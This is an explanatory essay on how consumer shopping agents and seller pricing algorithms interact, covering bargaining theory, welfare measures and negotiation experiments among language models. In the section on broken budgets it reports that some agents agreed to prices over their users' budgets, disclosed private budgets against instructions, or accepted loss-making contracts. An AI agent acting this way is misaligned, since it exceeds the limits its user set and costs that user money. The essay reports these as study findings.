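# Welfare and stability when user agents bargain against seller algorithms

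## What user agents and seller algorithms do, and what has to be judged

A user agent is software that searches, negotiates or buys on behalf of a consumer. A seller algorithm is software that sets a seller's prices, offers or presentation. It can be a fixed rule (one cent below the cheapest rival), a program that learns from past sales, or a language model that writes the offer. Airlines and online shops have priced by algorithm for many years, mostly for human buyers. During 2026 several large technology companies released user agents to the public, and software now acts for both buyer and seller in a small but fast-growing number of purchases.

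Legal scholars discussed the possibility well before these products existed. Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren's *Algorithmic Consumers* (2017) noted that writing on commercial algorithms had dealt mainly with those used by suppliers. It described software for buyers that would predict what a person wants, choose the product, negotiate, complete the purchase, and even join with other buyers' software to get better terms. Whether users benefit depends on how sellers respond, since a seller can adjust its prices and offers to a buyer's software as readily as to a buyer.

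### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Suppose a user tells her agent to find a neutral pair of running shoes in her size, under $120, delivered by Friday. She hasn't said whether she would pay $125 for a much better shoe, or whether she minds orange. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this to the problem of incomplete contracts in economics, because nobody can write down a preferred choice for every set of products that might turn up. The agent has to fill the gaps, and it may choose differently than she would have.

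When the agent then looks for offers, the seller algorithm determines which shoes come up, in what order, at what price and with which coupon. Some of this presentation is already designed for software. Walmart (2025) reasoned that agents may respond less than people do to emotional images, and so saw a need for advertising and search optimisation made specially for them. Google, together with Walmart, Shopify, Etsy and Target, has developed a Universal Commerce Protocol, a common format for dealings between agents and stores' systems. According to RetailWire's *Walmart Plans to Overhaul 650 Stores*, the protocol lets retailers put personalised offers and loyalty prompts into the conversation.

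Next the agent compares what it has found, stops searching, and either asks the user for approval or buys. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which counts orders in the fraud-prevention firm's own merchant network, distinguishes two ways that agents check out. ChatGPT and Google use commerce protocols, in which the store hands its checkout to the agent. Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and some others use the store's ordinary web pages as a shopper would, filling the cart and typing in the card details. The share of agent orders placed through store pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7, 2026, to 80% in the week of November 23. Most of that increase is probably due to Muse, which came out between those weeks.

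What each side learns about the other depends on the route. On ordinary pages the agent sees the price, description and delivery date, as any visitor does, but not the seller's costs. The store sees a visitor that looks much like the automated traffic its security rules try to stop, and it loses the record of how the shopper decided. When people shop on Amazon directly, the company records what they search for, open and compare, as the Chinese business site Huxiu explains in *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026). Amazon uses those records to sell advertising space, and its advertising revenue was about $68.6 billion in 2025. If Muse does the comparing, Amazon may ship the shoe without learning why it was chosen.

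Retailers that cooperate with agents still try to keep some control over the sale and the customer's data. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an arrangement under which customers could fill a basket and pay inside Google's Gemini, with Walmart handling the order. By October, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, took over the basket once a shopper picked a Walmart item, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Walmart has also announced an Agent Gateway, a direct connection for approved agents. Customers can use it to buy their usual brands without giving the agent their personal data or purchase history, according to Сизов's *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (2026).

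Walmart customers can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). They set that limit in their Walmart account, so the seller holds a number that a careful haggler would keep private. The limit is what the agent may spend without approval, not what the customer is willing to pay for an item, and a store need not use it to set prices. Still, anyone designing such a market should take into account that the seller holds it.

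### Four ways of arriving at a price

The shoes had a posted price, which the shop sets and the buyer accepts or declines, so all of the agent's skill goes into searching and comparing. A personalised offer varies with what the seller algorithm infers about the customer. For example, only some people might receive a coupon. When an agent haggles in natural language, it exchanges messages with a person or a language model until they agree or one side walks away. Phrasing and patience can affect the price, and two programs can get through many rounds very quickly. On an exchange, many parties send orders for an identical item, such as a share, to a central system that matches them by fixed rules, and the price can change with every order.

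Evidence about agents comes from all four settings, and a finding from one may not hold in another. For example, an agent that haggles badly doesn't hurt its user if the seller never haggles. An agent that reveals how eager its user is to buy can do a lot of harm when the seller tailors the offer, but none when everyone pays the same posted price.

### The vocabulary of a trade

Suppose the user would pay at most $120 for the shoes, and the shop would accept no less than $80, which is what it costs to supply them. These are their reservation prices. The $40 difference is the surplus, the gain from the trade. The price determines how the surplus is divided but doesn't change its size. At $110, the user keeps $10 and the shop keeps $30. At $90, the user keeps $30 and the shop keeps $10.

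The total gain can change if the sale fails or the agent buys the wrong pair. If the agent's maximum is $85 and the seller algorithm's minimum is $95, there is no sale and the whole $40 is lost, although any price between $80 and $120 would have left both sides better off. If the agent buys a pair she values at only $70, and it also cost the shop $80 and sold for $90, she loses $20, the shop gains $10, and together they are $10 worse off.

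An equilibrium is a state in which nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour while everyone else's stays the same. If one shop cuts its price to $95 and a rival responds with $94, the market reaches equilibrium only when neither shop would gain from another change, whether or not the resulting prices are good for buyers.

On an exchange, a market maker is a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell. For instance, a market maker might offer to buy a share at $9.99 and sell it at $10.01, earning the two-cent difference in return for the risk of holding shares whose value may change. Liquidity is how much can be traded at once without moving the price far. A market where an order for 50,000 shares lifts the price by a cent is more liquid than one where the same order lifts it by a dollar.

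### How far deployment had gone by December 2026

International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) reports that the two largest American retailers have taken opposite positions on outside agents. Meta launched Muse on September 8, and twelve days later Amazon began blocking it for breaking Amazon's terms of service. Amazon has also moved to restrict Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, and promotes its own instead. Walmart announced on October 21 that it would allow outside agents on its own conditions. Its gateway starts as a trial for companies and developers. Walmart says its ordinary website can be slow and error-prone for automated programs, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026).

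Shopify, whose software runs other merchants' online shops, welcomed Muse in the same month that Amazon banned it (Goswami, 2026, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*). According to PYMNTS, the shopping channel QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout. Сизов notes that various travel and booking sites have shut agents out altogether.

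Users delegate very little of their buying to agents. Agents made less than 1% of Black Friday and Cyber Monday purchases, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). The head of the marketing firm Accenture Song gave the same figure and thought it could reach 10% next year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that Americans spent a record $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday and that AI-driven visits to retail sites rose 91% from the year before. These visits include people who follow a chatbot's link and then do the shopping themselves.

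The more exact estimates disagree widely:

- The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders over the long weekend, Landymore (2026) writes in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, citing the New York Times. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier came to $40 billion, which would put agents at about 0.05%.
- Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, gives one order in 6,150, or about 0.016%.
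- Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026) gives 0.4% of transactions by number and 0.2% by value.

That last pair of figures is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. In Forter's network, the average agent order was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. If agents placed 0.4% of orders at those averages, they would account for nearly 0.9% of the value, so the two sets of figures can hardly describe the same orders. The estimates are all below 1% but differ by a factor of about 25, presumably because each covers different merchants and defines an agent's order differently.

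Agent orders have grown steeply from almost nothing. Forter counted 16 times as many at the end of November as in the first week of September. A disproportionate share of the money goes to larger purchases. The average is $509 for travel, $249 for physical goods and $119 for food delivery.

Far more people take shopping advice from AI than let it buy for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites figures showing that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trusted it to handle transactions. A survey by the research firm Gartner, reported by Huxiu, found that 31% would let AI narrow down the options, while 11% would let it decide even low-risk everyday purchases. According to PYMNTS, 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website, which blocks outside agents. Field data on fully delegated buying are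 therefore still thin, and much of the evidence has to come from experiments and from other markets.

### What has to be judged

"Is this market good for users?" bundles together several questions that can have different answers.

User agents can affect both the total gains from trade and who gets them. They add to the total when they find a match the user would have missed or save her an evening of comparing products. They reduce it when they buy the wrong thing or let a worthwhile deal fail. Lowering the price of a pair of shoes from $110 to $90 shifts $20 to the user without changing the total. A market can complete every worthwhile trade and still leave users with almost none of the gains.

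User agents can also affect people who don't have them. Suppose another customer values the same shoes at $105 and shops by hand. She buys them at a posted price of $100. If the shop raises the posted price to $115 and has its algorithm offer $90 to customers whose agents compare prices, she no longer buys. Every agent user does well, but the $25 difference between her value and the shop's cost is lost. If instead the shop must charge everyone the same price and enough shoppers compare, the price falls and she benefits without using an agent.

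The last question is whether prices settle, keep cycling, or move abruptly when many programs react to the same thing at once. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents' mistakes don't distort market prices if each consumer has little influence on the price and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. It isn't safe to assume that the mistakes are independent or that they average out to zero. A bias in one widely used agent repeats across all its users, and in the last full week of November a single product, Muse, placed 53% of the agent orders that Forter saw.

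### Why financial exchanges matter, and how shops differ

Financial exchanges have the richest record of algorithms trading with each other. Programs have traded there for decades, for large sums and under many different rules. Exchanges also record the precise time of every order, including cancelled and unmatched ones, so researchers and regulators can work out who gained at whose expense. Online retail has no comparable record. The shop knows which offers it made, and the agent's maker may know which ones the agent passed over, but outsiders usually can't see either.

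Lessons from financial exchanges need adjusting before they apply to shops, for at least four reasons. First, most shops post prices and wait for buyers, who cannot publish bids or resell to a market maker. Second, goods vary more. Shares of the same class in a company are interchangeable, but two pairs of shoes at the same price may differ in fit, durability and return terms, so an agent can get a low price and still choose badly. Third, any given product has few sellers, who face the same rivals every day and can each refuse an agent entry. Persistently high prices are therefore a more serious worry than in a busy share market with hundreds of traders. Fourth, shop prices change more slowly. Many stand for hours or days, while share prices can change within a fraction of a millisecond, so there is less to gain from being first.

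## Setting a benchmark for welfare

The obvious standard for judging a market is that a sale goes through whenever the buyer values the product at more than it costs the seller. When agents bargain in private, they usually can't meet that standard, however good they are, because each side knows its own reservation price but not the other's, and each can get a better price by seeming less keen than it is. Sometimes both overdo this and lose a sale that would have benefited them.

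### Why perfect hagglers lose good deals

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can remove this loss entirely. They considered one seller with one object and one possible buyer, under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own value or cost, and treats the other's as a random number unrelated to its own.
- The two ranges of possible numbers overlap, and every number within each range has some chance of coming up.
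- Both sides judge a deal by its expected gain in money and don't mind risk.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose by it.
- Nobody outside subsidises the deal.

If all five conditions hold, no set of rules will lead two self-interested parties, each responding as well as possible to the other, to trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. This is true whether they exchange sealed offers, negotiate for a hundred rounds or hire a mediator.

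A mediator can replace any bargaining procedure by asking each side for its true number in confidence and then playing the strategy that side would have used. The outcome is the same, and neither side gains by lying, because the mediator already bargains as well for each side as that side could for itself. The proof therefore only needs to establish what a mediator can achieve when neither side has a reason to lie.

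Suppose this mediator completes every worthwhile sale. It can stop the buyer from understating her value by charging her the lowest value she could have reported and still got the shoes, which is the shop's cost. It can stop the shop from overstating its cost by paying it the highest cost it could have reported and still made the sale, which is the buyer's value. If she values the shoes at $120 and they cost the shop $80, she pays $80, the shop receives $120, and the mediator is $40 short. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other scheme of payments makes the expected shortfall smaller. When value and cost are both equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall is 1/6, equal to the whole expected gain from trade.

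The theorem's conditions matter. If everyone knows that the shoes cost the shop at most $80 and that the user values them at no less than $100, a fixed price of $90 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give a case with gaps between the possible values, in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and a price of 2 completes every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that efficient trade becomes possible if the parties are averse enough to risk, or if the purchase changes their wealth enough to affect how much they want the object. Neither effect is likely to be large for a pair of shoes. But the theorem also leaves out some causes of failure, such as different estimates of a used item's quality.

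### The loss in numbers

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses a simple rule that lets us calculate the loss exactly. The buyer submits a sealed bid b and the seller a sealed ask a. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no sale. Let the buyer's value v and the seller's cost c each be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

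Suppose the asks that the buyer might face are spread evenly upwards from some lowest ask L. If she raises her bid slightly, she may catch an ask that was just out of reach, and gain v − b. But she also pays half of the increase in every case where her bid would have succeeded anyway, and the chance of that is proportional to b − L. Her best bid balances the two:

v − b = (b − L)/2, so b = (2v + L)/3.

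The seller reasons in the same way, with H as the highest bid it might face:

a − c = (H − a)/2, so a = (2c + H)/3.

The lowest ask comes from a seller with zero cost, so L = H/3. The highest bid comes from a buyer with a value of 1, so H = (2 + L)/3. Together these give L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and therefore

b = 2v/3 + 1/12 and a = 2c/3 + 1/4.

A buyer with a value below 1/4 would bid more than that value, but the bid never wins because no seller asks less than 1/4. The bid reaches the ask only when 2(v − c)/3 is at least 1/6, so the buyer and seller trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4.

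The surplus from a sale is the gap g = v − c. Positive gaps have probability density 1 − g, because small gaps can arise in more ways than large ones. If every worthwhile sale went through, the expected surplus would be the integral of g(1 − g) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The pair trades only when the gap is at least 1/4, and starting the integral there gives 9/64. The pair therefore realises about 84% of the surplus that full information would allow. It completes only 56% of the worthwhile sales, but the sales it misses have the smallest surplus.

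When values and costs range from $0 to $200, a sale requires the user's value to exceed the shop's cost by at least $50. If a user values the shoes at $120 and they cost the shop $80, the user's agent bids $96.67 and the shop asks $103.33. The sale fails and they lose a $40 surplus, although neither side made a mistake.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other bargaining rule yields more for these uniform values. Crawford (2015) points out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* that this is a coincidence of the uniform case. For most other distributions, splitting the difference falls short of the best available rules. The game also has other equilibria.

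Better reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce the loss. Crawford replaces the perfect reasoners with traders who hold simple beliefs about each other. Traders who think the other side's offer could be anything from 0 to 1 are too optimistic and bargain too hard. They trade only when the gap is at least 1/2, and so realise half the attainable surplus. Traders who expect to meet such an optimist are too pessimistic and concede more. They trade when the gap is at least 1/6 and realise more than nine-tenths of the attainable surplus, so a pair of mistaken agents can achieve more joint surplus for their principals than a pair of perfect ones. Users may not choose such agents, though. Hadfield and Koh warn that if people can freely choose how tough their agents are, they may compete to field the toughest and destroy surplus.

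An intermediary that both sides must use can reduce the gains from trade. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's uniform example, a broker who maximises its own profit lets the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2. The total gain falls to 1/12, and the broker keeps half of that. A marketplace that controls the only route between user agents and sellers would have a similar incentive to restrict trade.

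### Pooling buyers and sellers

Most of this loss disappears when many people trade the same thing together. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies a market where m buyers each want one item and m sellers each have one. All submit offers at once, and the market sets a single price that matches supply to demand. In this version, sellers can't influence the price at which they sell, so they ask for their true cost. Buyers still bid below their values, but by less as the market grows. With uniformly distributed values, in one equilibrium each buyer bids m/(m + 1) times their value, which is two-thirds of it with two buyers and about 92% with twelve.

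They compare this auction with a price fixed in advance at 0.5, where a lottery decides who trades if the numbers don't match. The share of attainable surplus lost is as follows (the figures for a single pair follow from the same rules):

| Traders on each side | Double auction | Fixed price with lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| 6 | 0.75% | 16.1% |
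| 12 | 0.18% | 12.6% |

The fixed price does poorly because a lottery is as likely to exclude someone who badly wants the item as someone who hardly cares. The auction ranks people by their bids, and even when they shade those bids, the ranking mostly matches how much they value the item.

Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, proved a more general result that allows for misreporting on both sides and holds in any equilibrium. The amount by which traders misreport shrinks in proportion to 1/m and the loss in proportion to 1/m², so doubling both sides cuts the loss to about a quarter. With a fixed price, the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, according to Rustichini's 1992 working paper of the same title. Satterthwaite and Williams (2002), in *The Optimality of a Simple Market Mechanism*, found that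 no plausible alternative reduces the worst-case loss faster than the double auction.

Satterthwaite (2007) explains in *Double Auction Markets vs. Matching & Bargaining Markets* that the square comes from multiplying two effects. A trader in a larger market is less likely to set the price with their offer, so they have less reason to shade it. And anyone wrongly left out tends to be someone who had little to gain from trading.

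This favours pooling orders over private haggling, but there are two reasons for caution in retail. The first is that private haggling also improves when people can easily try again. Satterthwaite compares a central auction with a market where buyers and sellers meet in pairs, bargain, and move on if they fail. As the cost and delay of finding the next partner shrink, both approach efficiency at the same rate. An agent that can approach another shop within seconds may therefore get much of the benefit of an auction.

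The number of sellers also matters. Satterthwaite and Williams report an extension to unequal numbers of buyers and sellers, in which the limit on shading depends on the size of the smaller side. A million user agents facing three shops don't make a large market in this sense. Each seller in the model also has only one item, whereas a shop with thousands of pairs in stock has more reason to influence the price.

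### Random traders and the power of rules

These results assume traders who reason perfectly. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder instead tested "zero-intelligence" trading programs, which made random offers and learned nothing. Ladley's review of later research calls these experiments seminal. The programs traded in a continuous double auction, where anyone can post an offer at any time and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets the lowest ask. In one version, each buyer program bid at random between zero and the item's value to it, and each seller program asked at random between its cost and an upper limit. In the other, the programs could trade at a loss.

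With the ban on losses, the random programs realised close to 100% of the attainable surplus, almost as much as human traders in the same kind of market. By the end of a trading period, their prices were also about as close to equilibrium as the human traders' prices. Without the ban, the programs did markedly worse. Gode and Sunder concluded that market discipline mattered more than the traders' intelligence or learning.

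A ban on losses does not by itself guarantee the largest total gain. Suppose three buyers value an item at $120, $100 and $70, and three sellers have costs of $60, $80 and $110. The total gain is largest, at $80, when the first two buyers buy from the first two sellers. If the $120 buyer instead buys from the $110 seller, the $100 buyer from the $80 seller and the $70 buyer from the $60 seller, all three trades are profitable but the total gain is only $40. An open auction makes this unlikely because the highest bids and lowest asks trade first, and the $70 buyer never bids above $70 and the $110 seller never asks less than $110.

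Later work narrowed the conclusion. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, random traders' average prices can be far from equilibrium, by a predictable amount. A market can thus realise nearly all the surplus and still give most of it to one side. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the original results and found that they depend crucially on a subtle assumption about the trading protocol. This weakens the claim about double auctions in general, but is further evidence that small details of the rules matter. Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, used reinforcement learning to find better strategies against simple zero-intelligence traders. So a trader can profit from a better strategy even if the market doesn't need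 clever traders to be efficient.

*Importance of Being Intelligent* (Sunder, 2022) still attributes social surplus to the rules and structure of markets. I would put more weight on the later studies' suggestion that good rules can secure most of the total surplus, while the agents' relative skill affects who gets it.

 Shops with posted prices have no competing bids to sort buyers and sellers, so there the rules do less of the work.

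### A scorecard

Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, separate properties that designers can build into a market's rules, such as who has priority, from those that emerge only once agents act under the rules. The seven measures below all track emergent properties, so they must be taken while the market is operating.

In the earlier example, a customer who values a pair of shoes at $105 shops by hand and stops buying when the posted price rises from $100 to $115. The shoes cost the shop $80 a pair. Suppose there are four other customers: two value the shoes at $120, one at $100 and one at $70. The two $120 customers and the $100 customer now have agents. The agents pay $90 and $110 for the $120 customers, and $90 for the $100 customer. Each agent costs $2 to run, and the shop spends $9 on software to outguess them.

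| Measure | How to compute it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attainable surplus realised | Value minus cost, summed over completed sales and divided by the same sum over all worthwhile sales | $100 of $125, or 80% |
| Users' share | Users' value minus the price they paid, divided by the surplus on their purchases | $50 of $100, or 50% |
| Spread across users | Range of the shares that individual users keep | 25% to 75% |
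| Effect on non-users | Their surplus now, minus what the same people would have had without agents | A loss of $5 |
| Resources spent on winning the contest | Both sides' spending that affects only who gets the better price | $15, leaving $85 |
| Price variability | Standard deviation of percentage changes in the price paid for the same product over a set interval | Needs prices over time |
| Seller survival | Share of sellers still trading after a set period, with their profit before and after fixed costs | $41 towards fixed costs |

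The share of attainable surplus depends on values and costs that only a laboratory experimenter knows for certain. Elsewhere they must be estimated, and the limit a user gives her agent may be well below what the shoes are worth to her. A score of 84% may also be the best that private haggling allows, as in the uniform example. Comparing scores across markets is also risky. Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020) found that laboratory double auctions are more efficient when the potential gains are large. An agent that picks products more accurately may not leave its user better off once sellers change their prices.

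Users' share can rise while the total falls. In the uniform example, if the buyer's agent can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it offers half of her value. Her expected gain rises from 9/128 to 1/12, but the total drops from 9/64 to 1/8. Savings measured against the list price are an even poorer guide. The users who paid $90 appear to have saved $25 on the posted $115, but they paid only $10 less than before.

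How evenly gains are spread across users can depend on whether they are measured in dollars or as a percentage of the surplus. The customer who paid $110 and the one who values the shoes at $100 both gained $10, but the first kept a quarter of the surplus on her purchase and the second kept half. Users whose agents failed to complete a worthwhile purchase should be counted as gaining zero, or an agent that often loses deals will look better than it is.

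The effect on non-users is easy to misread because the group changes as people adopt agents. If keen bargain hunters get agents first, the people still shopping by hand will pay more on average even if no price has changed. Researchers have to track the same non-users over time or compare them with similar people in a market without agents.

Contest spending is hard to separate from useful spending because the same software may find a better shoe and haggle over its price. Fees can also overstate the resources used. If a user pays $2 for a service that takes 20 cents of computing and labour, the other $1.80 is transferred to the agent's maker rather than used up.

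Low price variability can mean that prices are steadily too high, and high variability may only reflect changing costs. List prices can stay fixed while personal coupons change, so a measure of variability should use the prices people paid. Daily averages can hide a price collapse that lasted a minute, so the measurement interval matters too.

Seller survival is the hardest measure to interpret on its own. Buyers may benefit when a high-cost shop closes if cheaper ones take over its customers, and a shop may survive only because its prices are too high or because advertising income covers its costs. New entrants and product quality are therefore worth recording alongside closures. In the example, a shop with $45 of rent and other fixed costs would lose $4 and eventually close, even though the market had realised 80% of the attainable surplus.

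## Comparing the deals that stronger and weaker agents strike

Two users can pay different prices for the same shoes because one of them has a better agent. To measure this effect, an experimenter keeps the goods, reservation prices and instructions fixed, changes the model on one side, and compares the results. The experimenter also has to count lost deals and violations of the user's instructions, since an agent can complete every purchase by ignoring its budget.

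The comparison also depends on the opponent. Using a live language model makes the test more like a real market, but the model behaves differently from one run to the next. A fixed program treats every agent alike, but it can't respond when an agent bargains better. Setting a model against a copy of itself mainly shows whether it does better as a buyer or as a seller.

### How much the price changes

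Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a December 2025 test in which agents traded real belongings for 69 employees, each given a $100 budget. Claude, Anthropic's language model, interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without consulting anyone.

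Anthropic ran four such markets in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that used Opus or one that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People exchanged goods for the deals in only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

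In the mixed markets, participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku (p = 0.001; chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand such experiments). Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, through an Opus agent in one and a Haiku agent in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more per item on average. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike for $38.

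Across all 782 sales in the four markets, having Opus was worth an estimated $2.68 to sellers and $2.45 to buyers, or about 13% and 12% of the mean price. The p-values (0.030 and 0.015) imply 95% ranges of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. Opus probably helped on both sides, but the size of the advantage is quite uncertain.

These estimates may also include more than haggling skill, because Opus agents could have found better opportunities in the first place. Raw average prices would be a worse measure of the buyer's effect. Opus agents sold to Haiku buyers for $24.18 on average and to Opus buyers for $18.63. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, and much of the excess may come from differences in what they bought. The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues, and no professional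 seller took part.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents negotiate over goods that people usually buy from businesses. They compiled a list of 100 electronic devices, vehicles and homes, and used 50 of them. The seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimated wholesale cost, while the buyer's agent knew the retail price and its budget. Nine models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3, played both roles against each other. The newest dates from early 2025.

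In the baseline, DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger bargainers, acted as both buyer and seller. Replacing the buyer with GPT-3.5 or one of two small Qwen models raised the average price by 1% to 2%, while replacing the seller with one of those three models lowered it by 7% to 14%. These averages cover only the 39 cases that every pairing completed, and homes dominate them, since the mean payment was about $1.4 million.

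A small percentage change in price can be a large percentage change in surplus. If the shoes are worth $120 to the user and cost the shop $80, each side gains $20 at a price of $100. A 2% price increase takes $2 of the user's $20 gain, and a 14% price cut takes $14 of the shop's. Zhu and colleagues describe the weaker sellers' losses of 7% to 14% as lost profit, but these are percentages of revenue, so the losses must be a larger share of profit.

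One plausible reason a weak seller lost so much more than a weak buyer is that both sides knew the retail price. It gave even a weak buyer a starting point, but didn't stop a weak seller from being talked down. Project Deal's second-hand goods had no such reference price, and there the model an agent used mattered about equally for buyers and sellers.

### Whether users notice

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction, rated on another seven-point scale, was 0.217 points higher with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.378).

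Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked everything they had bought and sold, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus, but an ordinary shopper, who sees only one price, has even less chance of noticing than these participants, who saw the results of all four markets side by side.

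Users may also care about mistakes that don't show up in price comparisons. One agent in Project Deal bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### Broken budgets and needless overpayment

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some agents agreed to prices their users had told them to refuse. The small model Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. More capable models weren't always safer, since o3 overspent in 2.7% of cases and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini in 0.4%.

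All the overruns occurred with budgets below the retail price. The test included budgets equal to the seller's cost and 20% below it, so agents faced many more hopeless negotiations than ordinary shoppers would. The overall overrun rates are probably higher than everyday purchases would produce, but may be realistic for a user who sends an agent after things she can barely afford.

When the budget was generous, at 20% above the retail price, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the list price. In the transcripts, this often began when the seller asked what the buyer could spend. Many agents answered, despite instructions to keep the budget private unless disclosure was necessary. The seller then moved its offer towards the disclosed budget. A rule blocking payments above the list price would prevent this loss.

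Buyers' discounts were also nearly nine percentage points larger with the tightest budgets than with the most generous ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents with more money bargain less. That is plausible, but the budget limit itself explains part of the gap, because an agent that can't spend more than the wholesale cost can only stay within its budget by getting a large discount.

Later models break such limits much less often. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a supplier and a business buyer agreed on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The agents were instructed to reject any contract that would lose money. In the main tests, which used the same model on both sides, the weakest tier of models agreed to such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the strongest tier never.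 Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models without the step-by-step reasoning of the others.

### Price gaps between newer models

A model that stays within its limits can still get a poor price. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in the same 1,800 negotiations against a fixed program. The program had a hidden reservation price, and in some negotiations no worthwhile deal was possible. Seven models never broke a hard limit, and the others broke one in at most about 2% of negotiations.

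Twelve of the 13 models completed at least 95% of the possible deals, but they kept very different shares of the surplus. Counting failed deals as zero, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 69% and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro kept 52%. On shoes with a $40 surplus, those shares are about $28 and $21. GPT-4o-mini kept 19%, less than a simple rule that always conceded 30% of the remaining distance to its limit.

The ranking didn't follow age or size very closely. Opus 4.7 kept slightly less than Opus 4.6, and Gemma 4 31B, a comparatively small model that anyone can download, kept 64% while GPT-5.5 kept 61%. But when Zhang and colleagues used price data from real Amazon products instead, the stronger models tended to gain and the weaker ones to lose, so the differences grew.

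Real sellers can improve their models too, and Liang and Xu's results show why that matters. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus when the buyer and seller each use either GPT-5.2 or the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini buys | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 buys | 52.3% | 37.9% |

A buyer who switches to the stronger model gains about ten percentage points against a weak seller, but fewer than three against a strong one. If both sides switch, the buyer gets four points less than before. The two smaller differences could well be chance, judging by the scatter in a similar part of the study, but there is no sign that buyers benefit when both sides switch.

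When models from different companies bargained, their general capability poorly predicted which one got more of the surplus. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. So a user can't assume that a model with better general test scores will bargain better.

### What the user contributes

How well an agent negotiates depends partly on its instructions. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, in which 253 people wrote instructions for the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The resulting agents took part in about 120,000 negotiations. Friendly agents reached agreement more often but kept less of the value in the deals they made, while dominant agents kept more. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, although many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do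 best, according to MIT Sloan.

In Project Deal, by contrast, instructions to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on sales or on the prices buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. The two results can both be right, because the competition's participants had five days to test their final instructions and the organisers chose a model that followed instructions closely. Project Deal relied on one short interview per person and was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect.

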